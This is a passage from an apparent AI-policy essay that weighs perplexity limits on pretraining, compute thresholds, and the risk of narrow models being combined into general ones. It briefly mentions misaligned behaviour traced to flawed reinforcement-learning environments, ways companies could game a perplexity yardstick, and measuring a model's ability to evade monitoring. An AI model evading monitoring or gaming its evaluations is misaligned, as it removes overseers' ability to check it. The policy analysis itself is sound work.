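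OpenAI's history suggests that such a limit could miss a lot of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although they came out almost three years apart. Unless a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens has distorted the comparison, nearly all of the progress between them must have come from training after pretraining.

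Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, and probably get much of their practice at acting from reinforcement learning on long tasks. A perplexity limit could therefore hold back knowledge while agency kept rising, a form of selective advancement that few people want.

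However, reinforcement learning works partly by bringing out what a model already learned in pretraining, so a fixed base model might eventually stop improving. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing base models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, the limit would come too late to control AI research, the skill that worries Forethought most.

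### Gaming the yardstick

Companies could also make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so a single such token in the test would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but might find it hard to tell whether a new training objective was a trick or an ordinary improvement.

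Log-perplexity, the average loss per token, is hard to compare between companies even when nobody cheats, because their models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, provided the companies used the same test text.

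The choice of text raises a harder problem. When Jha deleted half the experts from a general model, its perplexity rose sharply on chat but hardly at all on code. That model would look almost as capable as the original on OpenAI's test, which uses code, but much weaker on a test of ordinary conversation. A single score appears to measure general ability only when models are good at roughly the same things.

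Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because it would slow progress and create a standard that others could improve. Their larger worry is that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. Capabilities could jump if the limit ended or if somebody stole the methods. They would therefore also limit research on pretraining methods.

Kaplan would instead track several things besides loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He would combine this with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait for a period after training a new model before using it to develop stronger AI. The waiting period doesn't require capabilities to be separable, because it restricts how the company uses the model. Like other forms of withholding, it depends on the company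 keeping to it.

### Dangerous specialists and assembled generalists

These rules could permit a narrow model that is dangerous in itself, or several narrow models that together function as a general one.

| Rule or proposal | A hazardous narrow model | Narrow models working together |
|---|---|---|
| EU definition | Outside the duties for general-purpose models | Could escape if each model is below the threshold |
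| Forethought | Restricted only if the training run is very large | Could escape if each run is small or has a harmless aim |
| Aguirre | Lighter rules, and possibly a safe harbour | Restricted if regulators assess the whole system |
| Treaty exemptions | Could qualify if its field seems safe | Depends on what the overseeing body checks |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Not covered | Covered if the whole outperforms people at nearly everything |
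| Perplexity limit | No meaningful score | Missed unless somebody tests the models together |

The drug-design model that proposed nerve agents would pass almost all of these tests. It was small, had no autonomy, and belonged to medicine, one of the fields that treaty drafts would exempt. Large models can also fall outside the rules. The DNA model Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so its training took around 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 20 times the EU threshold. But it generates DNA, which isn't on the EU's list of outputs. Its developers voluntarily left viruses that infect humans out of the training data.

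This gap is less damaging to the proposals than it looks, because most of them aim to prevent people from losing control of AI, and a model that only lists molecules can't take control of anything. Governments can deal with hazardous specialized models through rules for each field, such as controls on dangerous chemicals and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A treaty with an exemption for medicine would need to exempt particular uses of a model rather than the whole field, and require tests for toxic or infectious designs.

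Combined systems are a more serious problem for rules that apply to one model at a time. A developer could train ten language models on different subjects with 9 × 10²² operations each. Each would be below the EU threshold, but their total would be nine times the threshold, and a router could send each request to the right model. Mixture-of-experts methods such as BTX already join separately trained experts in a similar way. Aguirre wants people to combine tools into larger systems, as Drexler wanted for his separate services, provided humans keep control. Aguirre's cap on computation during operation could help enforce that condition, but only if regulators count the computation of all the models running together.

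A collection of narrow models needs something to divide up the work, notice failures and decide what to do next. In Anthropic's protein-design project, general models did this while narrow ones made the detailed predictions. A ban on training new general models wouldn't remove the ones people can already download, such as GLM-5.3, so anyone could use one to coordinate the narrow systems the ban allows. Regulators would therefore have to test narrow models together with the best general model available to the public, and repeat the tests whenever a better one came out.
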